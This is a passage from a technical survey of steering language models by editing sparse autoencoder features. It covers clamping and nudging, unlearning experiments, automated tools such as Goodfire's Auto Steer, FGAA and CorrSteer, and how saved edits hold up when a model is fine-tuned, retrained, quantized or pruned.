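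The minimum clamp did no better than the ordinary one, so the problem was probably not that clamps sometimes lowered an active feature. Another possible cause is that the paper's formula defines z_f as the raw encoder score, before the threshold that sets weak scores to zero. If the code also used the raw score, a clamp to 2 on a token with a raw score of −30 would add 32 units of the feature's direction. This would fit Wu and colleagues' observation that small clamp values affected replies in much the same way as large ones.

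The difference also shrank with model size, and at layer 31 of the larger model the clamp won about as many comparisons as the nudge. Jørgensen and Hansen used clamps on Gemma 2 9B and came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, so clamping can work on these models. The Eiffel Tower result comes from a single feature, so it is weak evidence about features in general. A user can reasonably test both edits and choose a strength for each.

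### Several features at once

If the features are in the same layer, an edit to several of them adds up the separate changes:

h' = h + Σ (αᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

In the two-feature example, clamping f to 8 and g to 0 gives (3, 1) + 5(1, 0) − 2.6(0.6, 0.8) = (6.44, −1.08).

Adding features also makes the edit larger, especially if their directions are similar. A nudge of 5 on f alone adds a vector of length 5. A nudge of 5 on both f and g adds (8, 4), which has a length of 8.9. If the two directions were at right angles, the length would be 7.1. Someone who adds a second feature without reducing the strengths may therefore make the model produce gibberish and wrongly blame the new feature. Neuronpedia's common multiplier can scale all the strengths down together. Liu and colleagues combine all their selected features into a single vector, which leaves only one strength to tune.

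Related features are normally active together, so editing several might work better than editing one. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* edits several language features across several layers for this reason.

The Eiffel Tower experiment gave little support to this idea. The experimenters found 19 features that clearly referred to the tower and selected eight of them in four middle layers. Testing every combination of strengths would have been impractical, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how good each setting is and uses the estimate to choose the next one to try. Editing two or eight features scored only marginally higher overall than editing one. Fluency and relevance rose, but mentions of the tower fell slightly.

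The features may have been largely redundant, since the ones in layers 15 and 19 were active on several of the same texts. The search may also have missed the best settings because the scores were noisy. Editing across layers is a further complication because the edit at layer 15 changes the activations that the edit at layer 19 receives. A clamp accounts for this change by measuring the feature first, but a nudge adds its full amount regardless.

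### Predicting the strength

Testing strengths feature by feature is slow, so *Look Before You Steer* examined whether the SAE's weights could predict the strength each feature needs. The researchers selected features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and had some effect on the model's output. They steered with each feature at strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points over 100 prompts.

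They compared this minimum strength with the feature's neighbour density, which is its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest decoder directions. Features in crowded regions tended to need less strength:

| Model and layer | Features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 16,000-feature SAE | 88 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, 65,000-feature SAE | 89 | −0.435 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 |
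| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 54 | −0.125 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

These figures exclude features that never reached the target, which made up 46% of those tested at layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B. The result for layer 24 of the 2B model isn't statistically significant, and many of the replies there had become incoherent.

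The proposed explanation is that boosting a feature also pushes along similar directions, which helps if the neighbouring features promote refusal too. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features in Gemma 2 9B were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. However, the study covers only refusal and only boosting. The neighbours of a feature for formal prose, for example, might promote something unrelated, in which case crowding would cause more side effects without making the edit more effective.

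Neighbour density can rank features, but it can't predict the strength each one needs. A regression on neighbour density and two other measures explained almost none of the variation in minimum strength on new features. This may be partly because the strengths tested were so far apart. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so a user would do better to try those three values than to rely on a prediction. The ranking is more useful for deciding which features to test first. With the larger SAE, neighbour density correlated more strongly with the required strength (−0.435) than the change in refusals at a strength of 1 did (−0.339).

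The refusal measure was also rough. It relied on matching stock phrases such as "I cannot" and detected only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. The researchers think this made the correlations look weaker than they are.

Features that need little strength can still cause side effects. Duan found that crowded decoder directions were the strongest predictor of side effects in GPT-2 small, but other properties mattered more in other models.

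### Why suppression is harder

Goodfire found that when several features were near-duplicates, boosting one was usually enough to produce a behavior, but preventing the behavior often required suppressing several. Splitting and absorption can also leave copies of the information in place after an edit ablates the obvious feature.

The reconstruction error e can also preserve information. In the two-feature example, ablating both f and g leaves e, which is (−1.56, −1.08). In a real model, e may include part of the concept that the user wants to remove. Leaving out e would remove that part, but also everything else the SAE missed.

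Ablation can subtract only as much of a feature as is present, while a boost can be as large as the user likes. This limit was clear in early work on unlearning, which tries to remove a model's knowledge of a subject without harming its other abilities.

### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Gemma models. They measured this knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

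Their worked example uses a Gemma 2B feature that is active on text about evolution and natural selection, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. They clamped the feature wherever it was active and left it alone elsewhere:

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | No noticeable change; probability of the correct answer, A, above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little change |
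| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | Probability of C above 0.99 |

Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp value went below −30. The feature's maximum activation was 10.88 on the WMDP questions but 2.6 on general web text. Setting the clamp to minus twice the maximum would therefore give about −22 with the WMDP questions, which is enough to change the answer, and about −5 with the web text, which had almost no effect.

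An SAE with ReLU never produces a negative activation, so clamping a feature to −20 inserts a large vector pointing away from the feature, which doesn't occur in normal use. The model also became confident in a wrong answer, whereas it might have become unsure if the knowledge were gone. When the researchers reordered the options, it still chose correctly in five of the 24 orderings.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction of the inserted vector mattered. They used the same features to decide when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to general text. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. For that model, the edit may have worked by disrupting the computation whenever the topic came up, in which case the features' meaning helped only to detect the topic.

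To cover more questions, the researchers discarded features often active on ordinary text and chose the 10, 20 or 50 most often active on hazardous biology text. Editing 10 features harmed predictions on general text less than editing 20 or 50. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that distorts a model's activations on the unwanted subject and preserves them on other text. The SAE edits could remove about as much knowledge as RMU. They appeared to harm predictions on general text less than RMU did, but they lowered accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more.

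Later methods suppress features differently. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the clamping rule and reports retaining safe knowledge better than both RMU and the earlier clamps. *CRISP* (2025) selects features that are more active on the unwanted subject than on other text, then trains the model to suppress them. This addresses a basic limitation of Farrell and colleagues' edits, which left the knowledge in the model's weights.

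Selecting features that can be suppressed without harming anything else is still difficult. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) chooses 64 features that are more active on the text to be forgotten, then suppresses the part of the activation in the span of their decoder directions. As the paper points out, this method selects features by their activity but edits along their decoder directions. A feature may be active only on the unwanted subject while its decoder direction overlaps with those of many harmless features. In the two-feature example, d_f and d_g together span the whole plane, so fully suppressing that space would erase every concept the model could represent there.

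Work on image generators has tried to solve this by changing how the SAE is trained. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes that ordinary SAEs often use the same features for related concepts, so suppressing one concept damages others. Its training method pushes the feature patterns of different concepts apart. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples to tie each concept to a single feature. This reduced the search for suitable settings by about 97% compared with the leading earlier SAE method, and improved accuracy by 28.4% when they removed nine objects one after another. However, someone has to choose the concepts before training the SAE, so users can't rely on this approach for requests nobody anticipated.

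## Systems that turn a request into edits automatically

Searching for features, choosing among them and tuning their strengths by hand can take dozens of trials for one request. The most complete attempt to automate this work was Auto Steer, which Goodfire launched in December 2024 as part of Ember, its hosted service for editing Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire built it to find suitable features and strengths from a short prompt, because this is hard to do by hand in a model as large as the 70B.

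### How Auto Steer worked

A user typed a request, such as "be funny", and named a model or an existing variant. The documentation page, Goodfire's *Auto Steer*, lists four steps:

1. Generate examples of text with and without the requested behaviour.
2. Find the features that best distinguish the two sets, which is a form of contrastive search.
3. Work out a value for each feature that encourages the behaviour.
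4. Return an edit set that pairs each feature with its value.

The first step allowed the process to start from a few words. Contrastive search normally needs texts from the user, but a language model can write as many as the search requires. But the edit then depends on how those texts represent the behaviour, so if the funny examples are mostly puns, the search will find features for puns.

Users could change the number of features and add their own edits. Goodfire advised them to test the results and to consider combining several Auto Steer edits for complex behaviours. A companion function, AutoConditional, took a description such as "pirates" and chose features for detecting that subject, so that users could apply another edit only when the model was on it.

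Goodfire published too little about these steps for anyone else to reproduce them. The documentation omits how many examples Auto Steer generated, which model wrote them, and the formula for ranking features. The formula matters because AxBench found that features chosen for detecting a concept were often poor at producing it. For its earlier Llama 3 demo, Goodfire ranked features by their estimated effect on the output. It calculated how sensitive the difference between the predicted token's score and the average score of all tokens was to each feature, then summed the results over all positions in the text. Auto Steer may have used a similar method or simply compared activations.

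The third step is the least clear, because "optimal" values could mean several things. An optimiser that rewards only the behaviour could choose values so high that the text becomes incoherent. One that also rewards coherence could still miss factual errors. Goodfire found such errors when it boosted a single pirate feature in Llama 3.3 70B and asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy. The style changed fully at a strength of about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still correct, but at 1 many were wrong, and the model gave astronomical measurements in knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, yet a judge model that rated coherence and pirate style still gave the reply a high score. Goodfire planned to describe its improved steering methods in a later research post.

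### Testing Auto Steer on exam questions

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed independent test in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They wrote 14 requests for a style or manner, such as humorous, professional, concise or empathetic. Four related to safety, including requests for persuasive and misleading replies. They applied each request to 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, taking three questions at random from each of its 57 subjects. The models had to reason in writing before answering, so the requested style could appear in their reasoning.

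Each model answered under four conditions: with no request (the control), with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. This produced 9,576 replies per model. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it satisfied the request. The researchers also checked the replies against the correct answers.

| Model and measure | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
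|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the 8B model and about 13 in the 70B model. It also reduced the 8B model's average coherence to a level rated minimal on the judge's rubric. Adding the request to the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy in both models. It strengthened the behaviour in the 8B model but weakened it in the 70B model.

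Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance. It did no harm, but it had very little effect. On the 70B model it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 over the control, so the test doesn't show that prompting can produce these behaviours without a loss of accuracy. A more forceful prompt might have changed the style more, but it might also have reduced accuracy.

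### Which requests did the most damage

The averages include both requests that the models already satisfied and requests that called for a large change. Exam questions naturally lead to formal, analytical answers, and the control replies scored about 4.9 for "professional" on both models, which left little room for Auto Steer to improve them. For "concise", "diplomatic" and "persuasive", the 8B model's accuracy with Auto Steer stayed at about 61%.

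The control replies scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for "humorous", "emotional", "empathetic" and "motivational". Auto Steer typically raised these scores to between 4 and 5, but often greatly reduced accuracy and coherence. The 8B model's accuracy fell to 32.2% for "humorous" and 33.3% for "emotional", with coherence at 1.4 and 1.8. The 70B model generally degraded less, although its accuracy fell to 36.3% for "motivational".

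The poor fit between some requests and the exam questions can't fully explain these losses. Sprejer and colleagues deliberately included poor fits, such as a request for humor on an algebra question, because real users also ask for things like empathy in a medical answer. But the 8B model's worst result was for "educational and accessible", which suits exam questions well. Its accuracy fell from 66.1% in the control to 24.7%, about what random guessing would achieve on questions with four options.

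The behaviour scores also need some caution. They clustered at 1 and 5, so Auto Steer usually either succeeded completely or had no effect, and few replies scored near the average of 3.34. The judge gave high marks for humour even to some text it considered barely coherent. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, the earlier, smaller test in which Llama 3.3 70B chose features from search results, shows how this might happen. When Auto Steer was set to make the model more creative, a story about a magical forest began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". The edit had apparently boosted features for *talking about* creativity, and a lenient judge could mistake the repeated words for creative writing.

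That earlier test used 30 prompts per request, most of them ordinary, such as explaining how a computer works. Auto Steer lowered coherence by only about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Prompting matched or beat it on behaviour for most requests, the reverse of the later result. The difference has several possible causes. The two tests used different rubrics, and Goodfire updated its software after the first one in January 2025. A request at the end of an open-ended prompt may also have more influence than one attached to an exam question.

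### What could have caused the losses

The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence than the ratings because it doesn't depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and applied the criteria for each behaviour, and Sprejer and colleagues did not check its scores against human ratings. However, they counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from replies that never reached an answer rather than from faulty knowledge or reasoning.

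Coherence and accuracy were correlated, at 0.302 in the 8B model and 0.307 in the 70B. Replies rated near 1 for coherence were correct 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those rated 5. Sprejer and colleagues take this as a sign that steering disrupts the model's reasoning and not just its wording. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.3 leaves about 91% of the variation unexplained, and hard questions could lower both scores without any steering.

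The most likely cause is excessive steering strength, but the test can't confirm this because it used only the values that Auto Steer chose. Lower values might have kept much of the behaviour with less damage, since the Eiffel Tower experiment showed how narrow the useful range can be. Choosing poor features, or too many of them, could produce the same pattern, and nobody outside Goodfire could examine the steps separately. Sprejer and colleagues expect similar results from other feature-based methods because Auto Steer follows a fairly standard procedure. This seems too broad, because Goodfire did not describe how Auto Steer set the values, which is the part most likely to matter.

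### Letting a language model choose the features

Researchers have described other automatic methods in enough detail to reproduce them, although none starts from quite the same input. In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue start from a task they want the model to do better. They gave 24 example questions with answers to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it for ten distinct concepts that would help answer such questions, each worded as an instruction to an assistant. They then used semantic search to find the two features of Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions best matched each concept.

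This produced 20 features per task. The features for a test that requires common sense to fill in a blank included "Instructions to identify causal relationships between events" and "Ownership and possession concepts across domains". Other matches were odd. The features for judging whether one sentence follows from another included one for boilerplate code, and those for classifying product reviews included two about recommendation systems. Claude never examined the features themselves, so nothing in the selection step would catch a poor match.

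A Bayesian optimiser, like the one in the Eiffel Tower experiment, then set a weight between −0.3 and 0.3 for each of the 20 features. Because the method keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, the edit changes the model's activations only along those features' directions. The optimiser tried 100 combinations of weights and measured the accuracy of each on up to 500 training questions. This meant up to 50,000 answers per task, although the optimiser abandoned unpromising combinations early. Farhang and colleagues then tested the three best combinations on new questions.

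On the fill-in-the-blank task, all three combinations beat the unedited model and generalised much better than combinations of 20 random features optimised the same way. This control separates the value of the descriptions from the value of tuning 20 numbers. The same edits, tuned only in English, also helped considerably in Portuguese and somewhat in Japanese and Chinese. On the sentence task, two of the three combinations beat the baseline. Accuracy on reviews improved little, but the unedited model was already at 94%, one point behind GPT-4.1-mini.

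The baselines are a reason to be cautious about small gains. Passing the model's activations through an unedited SAE should change nothing if the reconstruction error is added back. Yet on the fill-in-the-blank task, accuracy on the training questions was 62.2% with the unedited SAE and 70.6% without it, while accuracy on the test questions was 1.9 points higher with the SAE. Either the baseline left out the reconstruction error or the scores vary a lot between runs.

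### Aiming at a set of features

Soo, Teng and Balaganesh (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, automate feature selection without using descriptions. Their method, FGAA, compares feature activations on texts that show the desired behaviour and texts that don't. It then removes features active on more than 1% of tokens and those most active on the marker at the start of the text. It keeps a chosen number of the largest positive and negative differences as a target.

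These filters resemble Neuronpedia's and share their drawback. The first filter may discard features for a broad quality such as formality, because those features could be active on far more than 1% of tokens.

FGAA doesn't simply add up the decoder directions of the remaining features. As the two-feature example showed, pushing along one direction can also move other features. FGAA therefore uses an effect approximator, a linear model trained to predict how adding a vector x to the activation will change every feature:

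ŷ = xM + b

Here ŷ lists the predicted changes, M is a learned matrix, and b is the predicted change that doesn't depend on x. If t is the target, the steering vector is:

v = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

According to the approximator, the first term is the direction that raises the target most per unit of length. The second term corrects for the constant changes contained in b. FGAA then multiplies v by a strength and adds it to the activation at every token.

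Soo and colleagues tested FGAA on nine goals, including anger, praise, weddings and writing in French. For each goal, the steered model wrote 100 short continuations of "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence, and the score was the product of the two on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference in mean activations | 0.220 | 0.273 |
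| Effect approximator aimed at one feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

FGAA was the best method for eight of the nine goals on the smaller model but for only four on the larger one. Most of its advantage over boosting a single SAE feature directly came from the approximator, since using the approximator to target that one feature already did much better. Soo and colleagues also tuned the number of features in FGAA's target, and the best number varied by goal. The single-feature methods had no such setting, so the comparison somewhat favours FGAA.

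They also ran Gemma 2 2B on exam questions with three of the steering vectors. Accuracy stayed close to normal at steering strengths below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and approached zero above 150. The pattern was similar for every method they tested, which supports the suspicion that Auto Steer's edits were too strong.

### Starting from successful answers

*CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method that needs neither a request nor pairs of contrasting texts. It needs a set of prompts and a score for each reply, such as whether the answer was correct. The model answers the prompts, and CorrSteer records each feature's highest activation in each reply. It then calculates how closely these activations track the scores:

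rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) · Var(y))

Here zᵢ is feature i's highest activation in a reply and y is the reply's score. CorrSteer selects the features whose zᵢ correlates most positively with y, and sets each one's strength to its average zᵢ over the successful replies. This keeps the strengths within the range that the features reach in normal use and requires no optimiser. The edit applies only to tokens that the model writes.

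One version of the method selects a single feature, and another selects one per layer. A third starts with one per layer and drops those that don't help on separate validation questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, pruning kept features in 27 of 31 layers for a test of refusing harmful requests, but in only 5 of 31 for a harder version of MMLU. Results improved little beyond about 4,000 examples.

On Gemma 2 2B, the version of CorrSteer with one feature per layer raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, nearly matching fine-tuning at 55.8%. It changed 879 answers, compared with 2,724 for fine-tuning. About 21% of CorrSteer's changes (roughly 185) produced wrong answers, compared with 41% (roughly 1,120) for fine-tuning.

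A feature that correlates with good answers doesn't necessarily cause them, but some checks support the method. Features that only affect the answer's format could raise a multiple-choice score, but 89% of the gain on MMLU remained after the researchers removed them. When they chose features at random or shuffled the scores, accuracy fell to about 6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so those edits had probably broken the model's ability to give an answer at all. This drop shows that a bad selection is harmful, but it is weaker evidence about why a good one helps.

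The results on safety were more mixed. At the default strength, Gemma refused 60.4% of harmful requests, up from 46.4%, but it also refused 21.9% of harmless ones, up from 2.4%. At half that strength, it refused 54.6% of harmful requests and 9.5% of harmless ones. At twice the default, refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5% as the model became incoherent. A user who scored only harmful requests would not have noticed the increase in refusals of harmless ones.

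### What each method needs

| Method | Starting point | How it chooses features | How it sets values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Steer | A request in plain words | Compares generated examples | Optimisation, details unpublished | List of features and values |
| Optimized Semantic Steering | 24 example questions, then 500 for tuning | A language model suggests concepts and a search matches descriptions | Up to 100 trials to maximise accuracy | 20 features and weights |
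| FGAA | Texts with and without the behaviour | Compares activations, then filters | Effect approximator, with strength chosen separately | One steering vector |
| CorrSteer | About 4,000 prompts with scored replies | Correlates activations with scores | Average activation in successful replies | Features and strengths, usually in several layers |

Only Auto Steer worked from a request alone, but the other methods could be adapted. A language model could write the texts that FGAA compares, much as Auto Steer did. A judge model could score replies for humour, and CorrSteer could use those scores in place of correct answers. The judge's accuracy would then limit the results, and generating and scoring 4,000 replies is a lot of work for one change of tone.

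None of the four studies compared its method with any of the others, and their scores aren't on a common scale. Auto Steer lost accuracy and CorrSteer gained it, but CorrSteer selected features because they accompanied correct answers. FGAA is closer to Auto Steer in purpose, and its results suggest that automatic edits for a behaviour can leave exam performance largely intact if they are weak enough. But Soo and colleagues didn't measure accuracy and behaviour on the same replies, so edits weak enough to preserve accuracy may be too weak for some requests.

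The systems also differ in what a user can inspect. When a system outputs a list of features and values, the user can spot a feature with an irrelevant description and remove it. FGAA outputs a vector instead, but its target is such a list, which the user can read before the approximator converts it.

### What is available now

Goodfire had withdrawn its interface and API by February 2026, when Sprejer and colleagues published their results, so nobody can now rerun their test with lower strengths or see which features Auto Steer would choose for a new request. The underlying SAEs are still useful because Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released them openly in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Farhang and colleagues used the SAE for the 8B model but searched its descriptions through Goodfire's service, so anyone repeating their work needs another way to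 search them.

Goodfire's current product is Silico, an agent that plans and runs experiments on a model. It takes a research goal, and its tools include SAEs, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, which checked the company's pages in August 2026. Silico could presumably search for features and test edits, but Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a way to understand, debug and train models, and lists no equivalent of Auto Steer. Access is by request. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives an enterprise price of $1,000 per seat per month, with discounts and grants planned for safety researchers.

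Guide Labs designed its model Steerling-8B with concepts that users can add or suppress directly. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) combines several concepts in one edit. This approach needs no separate SAE, but it works only with Steerling-8B and the concepts that model has learned.

No public service appears to turn a request into a set of edits in one step, as Auto Steer did. The nearest substitute is probably Neuronpedia, which offers steering on its website and through an API, and accepts users' own vectors, such as those from FGAA. A developer could connect its search and steering functions to a language model that proposes edits and a judge that scores the results. Adding some factual questions would let the system reject edits that make the model less accurate.

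## Applying edits to model variants

A model variant can be a base model with a saved edit set, a fine-tuned or compressed version of the base model, or a model whose weights contain the edit. A saved edit set leaves the base model's weights unchanged but depends on a particular SAE. Fine-tuning and compression change the activations that the SAE takes as input, so its features may no longer match their descriptions. An edit in the weights needs no SAE at run time, but it is harder to adjust or remove.

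### A base model with a saved edit set

In Goodfire's retired service, a Variant object held the name of a base model and an ordered collection of feature edits. The `set` function edited one feature or gave the same value to a group, `clear` removed the edits to chosen features, and `reset` removed all edits. An edit could be a nudge (the default) or a pin, Goodfire's word for a clamp. Each feature could have only one edit, so a new value replaced the old one.

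The source code in Goodfire's documentation shows which fields a saved variant contained. In this example the model and field names are real, but the features and numbers are invented:

```
{
  "base_model": "meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct",
  "fastmodel_config": [
    {
      "feature_id": "a1f0",
      "feature_label": "formal language in official letters",
      "max_activation_strength": 6.2,
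      "index_in_sae": 20417,
      "mode": "nudge",
      "value": 0.5
    },
    {
      "feature_id": "c37e",
      "feature_label": "casual chat between friends",
      "max_activation_strength": 4.8,
      "index_in_sae": 3158,
      "mode": "pin",
      "value": 0.0
    }
  ]
}
```

The first entry boosts a feature for formal language, and the second ablates one for casual chat. The label helps a person read the file, while the ID and index identify the feature.

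The file doesn't record which SAE the index refers to, which layer and tokens to edit, or how large a change 0.5 represents. Goodfire's software supplied all of that. Someone with an old file could try to find the features in the SAEs that Goodfire released, but would have to work out the strengths again. Some settings also followed Goodfire's own conventions. For example, pin mode accepted true or false, which the code converts to 0.5 and −0.3, so "false" meant suppression below zero instead of ablation. A file meant to outlast its software should therefore include the SAE's exact version, the layer, the tokens, the unit of strength and preferably the decoder directions.

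To use a variant through OpenAI's software, a program sent the base model's name and the edits as separate parts of the request. Different variants could therefore share one copy of the model.

### Conditional edits

A fixed edit applies to every reply, including replies where it makes no sense. Goodfire's `set_when` function applied an edit only when other features met a condition. In an example from Goodfire's reference page, the variant boosts a pirate speech feature by 0.5 whenever a whale feature exceeds 0.3. The `abort_when` function stopped the reply, for instance when a feature for inappropriate content exceeded 0.8. The program that requested the reply then received an error, which it could handle by showing a standard message.

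The condition for an edit only has to detect something, so a feature with an accurate description of its inputs can work well as a condition even if boosting it does nothing. In AxBench, features chosen with labelled examples were good at detecting concepts, but choosing them this way did not improve steering. SAE features may therefore be more dependable as conditions than as edits.

Conditions can still fail, for example if absorption leaves a general whale feature inactive on "orca". Using several features reduces this risk, and the AutoConditional example in Goodfire's quickstart uses five. Conditions can also interact with edits. The quickstart stops a reply when pirate features exceed 0.75, so boosting those features in the same variant might cut its replies short. The saved fields shown above don't include conditions, so a user would have to store them separately.

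### When the base model has been fine-tuned

Researchers often train SAEs on a base model, which only continues text, while most users want to edit the chat model fine-tuned from it. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a base model's SAE could reconstruct the chat model's activations. It could at a middle layer of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where running the chat model on these reconstructions harmed its predictions about as little as using an SAE trained on the chat model. The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights an unusual amount.

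The base SAEs also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with exceptionally large activations, mainly line breaks and the marker at the start of the text. Some style features are active mainly on tokens like these. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens largely fixed the problem, whereas training a new one had taken 800 million. Kissane and colleagues thought base SAEs could probably steer chat models too, but they tested only reconstruction.

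*DLM-Scope* (2026) found similar results in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens instead of always working from left to right. SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions worked almost equally well in the instruction-tuned model, except at the deepest layer tested. Edits near the end of a model might therefore transfer less reliably, although many features with strong effects on the output are also there.

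An SAE can reconstruct a model variant's activations well even if its features are active on different text than in the original model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, then applied them to the chat versions. Switching from general text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%.

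They then ran the same text through both versions and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, they compared the set of features active in the base model, A, with the set active in the chat model, B:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The SAEs allowed 100 active features per token, so roughly 18 to 67 of the active features were the same in both versions. The SAE could describe both versions' activations well, but often with different features. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active without necessarily creating new ones.

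One experiment tested whether drift affects steering, using features related to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. It compared 64 features that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones in the chat model with 64 chosen the same way in the base model. Only five features were in both groups. Each group's decoder directions were combined to match a known refusal direction as closely as possible, and the result was added to the chat model's activations. The chat-model features made it refuse harmless requests about half the time, while the base-model features did so less than 5% of the time.

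This result covers one behaviour in one small model, and the known refusal direction helped set the weight of each feature. But it suggests that a sensible way to edit a fine-tuned model is to keep the base SAE if it reconstructs that model's activations well, and to repeat the search using those activations. Descriptions written from the base model's activations may no longer match the text that activates each feature.

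### Repeated training and compression

Further training of a model can make its SAE less useful, even when the SAE still reconstructs activations well. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on text generated by the previous round's model. They compared each round with a control given the same amount of training on real text. The original SAE became steadily worse on the models trained on their own output. In Gemma, the effect was largest in the late layer.

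Retraining the SAE on each new model mostly restored its reconstructions. But in Pythia, simple classifiers that used only the one, two or five most useful features still did worse than in the control, while classifiers that used every feature recovered. The features still contained the information, but it had spread across more of them. Results for Gemma varied by layer and measure.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified SAE that has no sparsity. Let the columns of W be its decoder directions, at right angles to each other, so that the reconstruction is WWᵀh. If Q is a rotation, replacing W with WQ gives the same reconstruction:

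(WQ)(WQ)ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh

But the activations change from z to Qᵀz. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn z = (1, 0), where one feature carries a concept, into about (0.71, 0.71), where two features share it. A real SAE's sparsity rule discourages this change because it uses an extra feature, so the argument shows only that accurate reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning. Someone who retrains an SAE for a new variant should therefore recheck the features in a saved edit set, even if their index numbers haven't changed.

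Compression creates another kind of variant. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran one SAE on Gemma 2 2B at several levels of precision. A feature "survived" if its activations in the original and compressed models had a correlation above 0.9 on the same tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

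| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, even though almost a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. Features with high peak activations were much more likely to survive. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Duan used simple rounding, so more careful quantization methods may preserve more features.

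Pruning compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, and here too the method affects how well an existing SAE works. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with half the weights removed. The share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after pruning with a method called Wanda, and to 7.7% after pruning the smallest weights. Pruning the smallest weights also reduced the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5.

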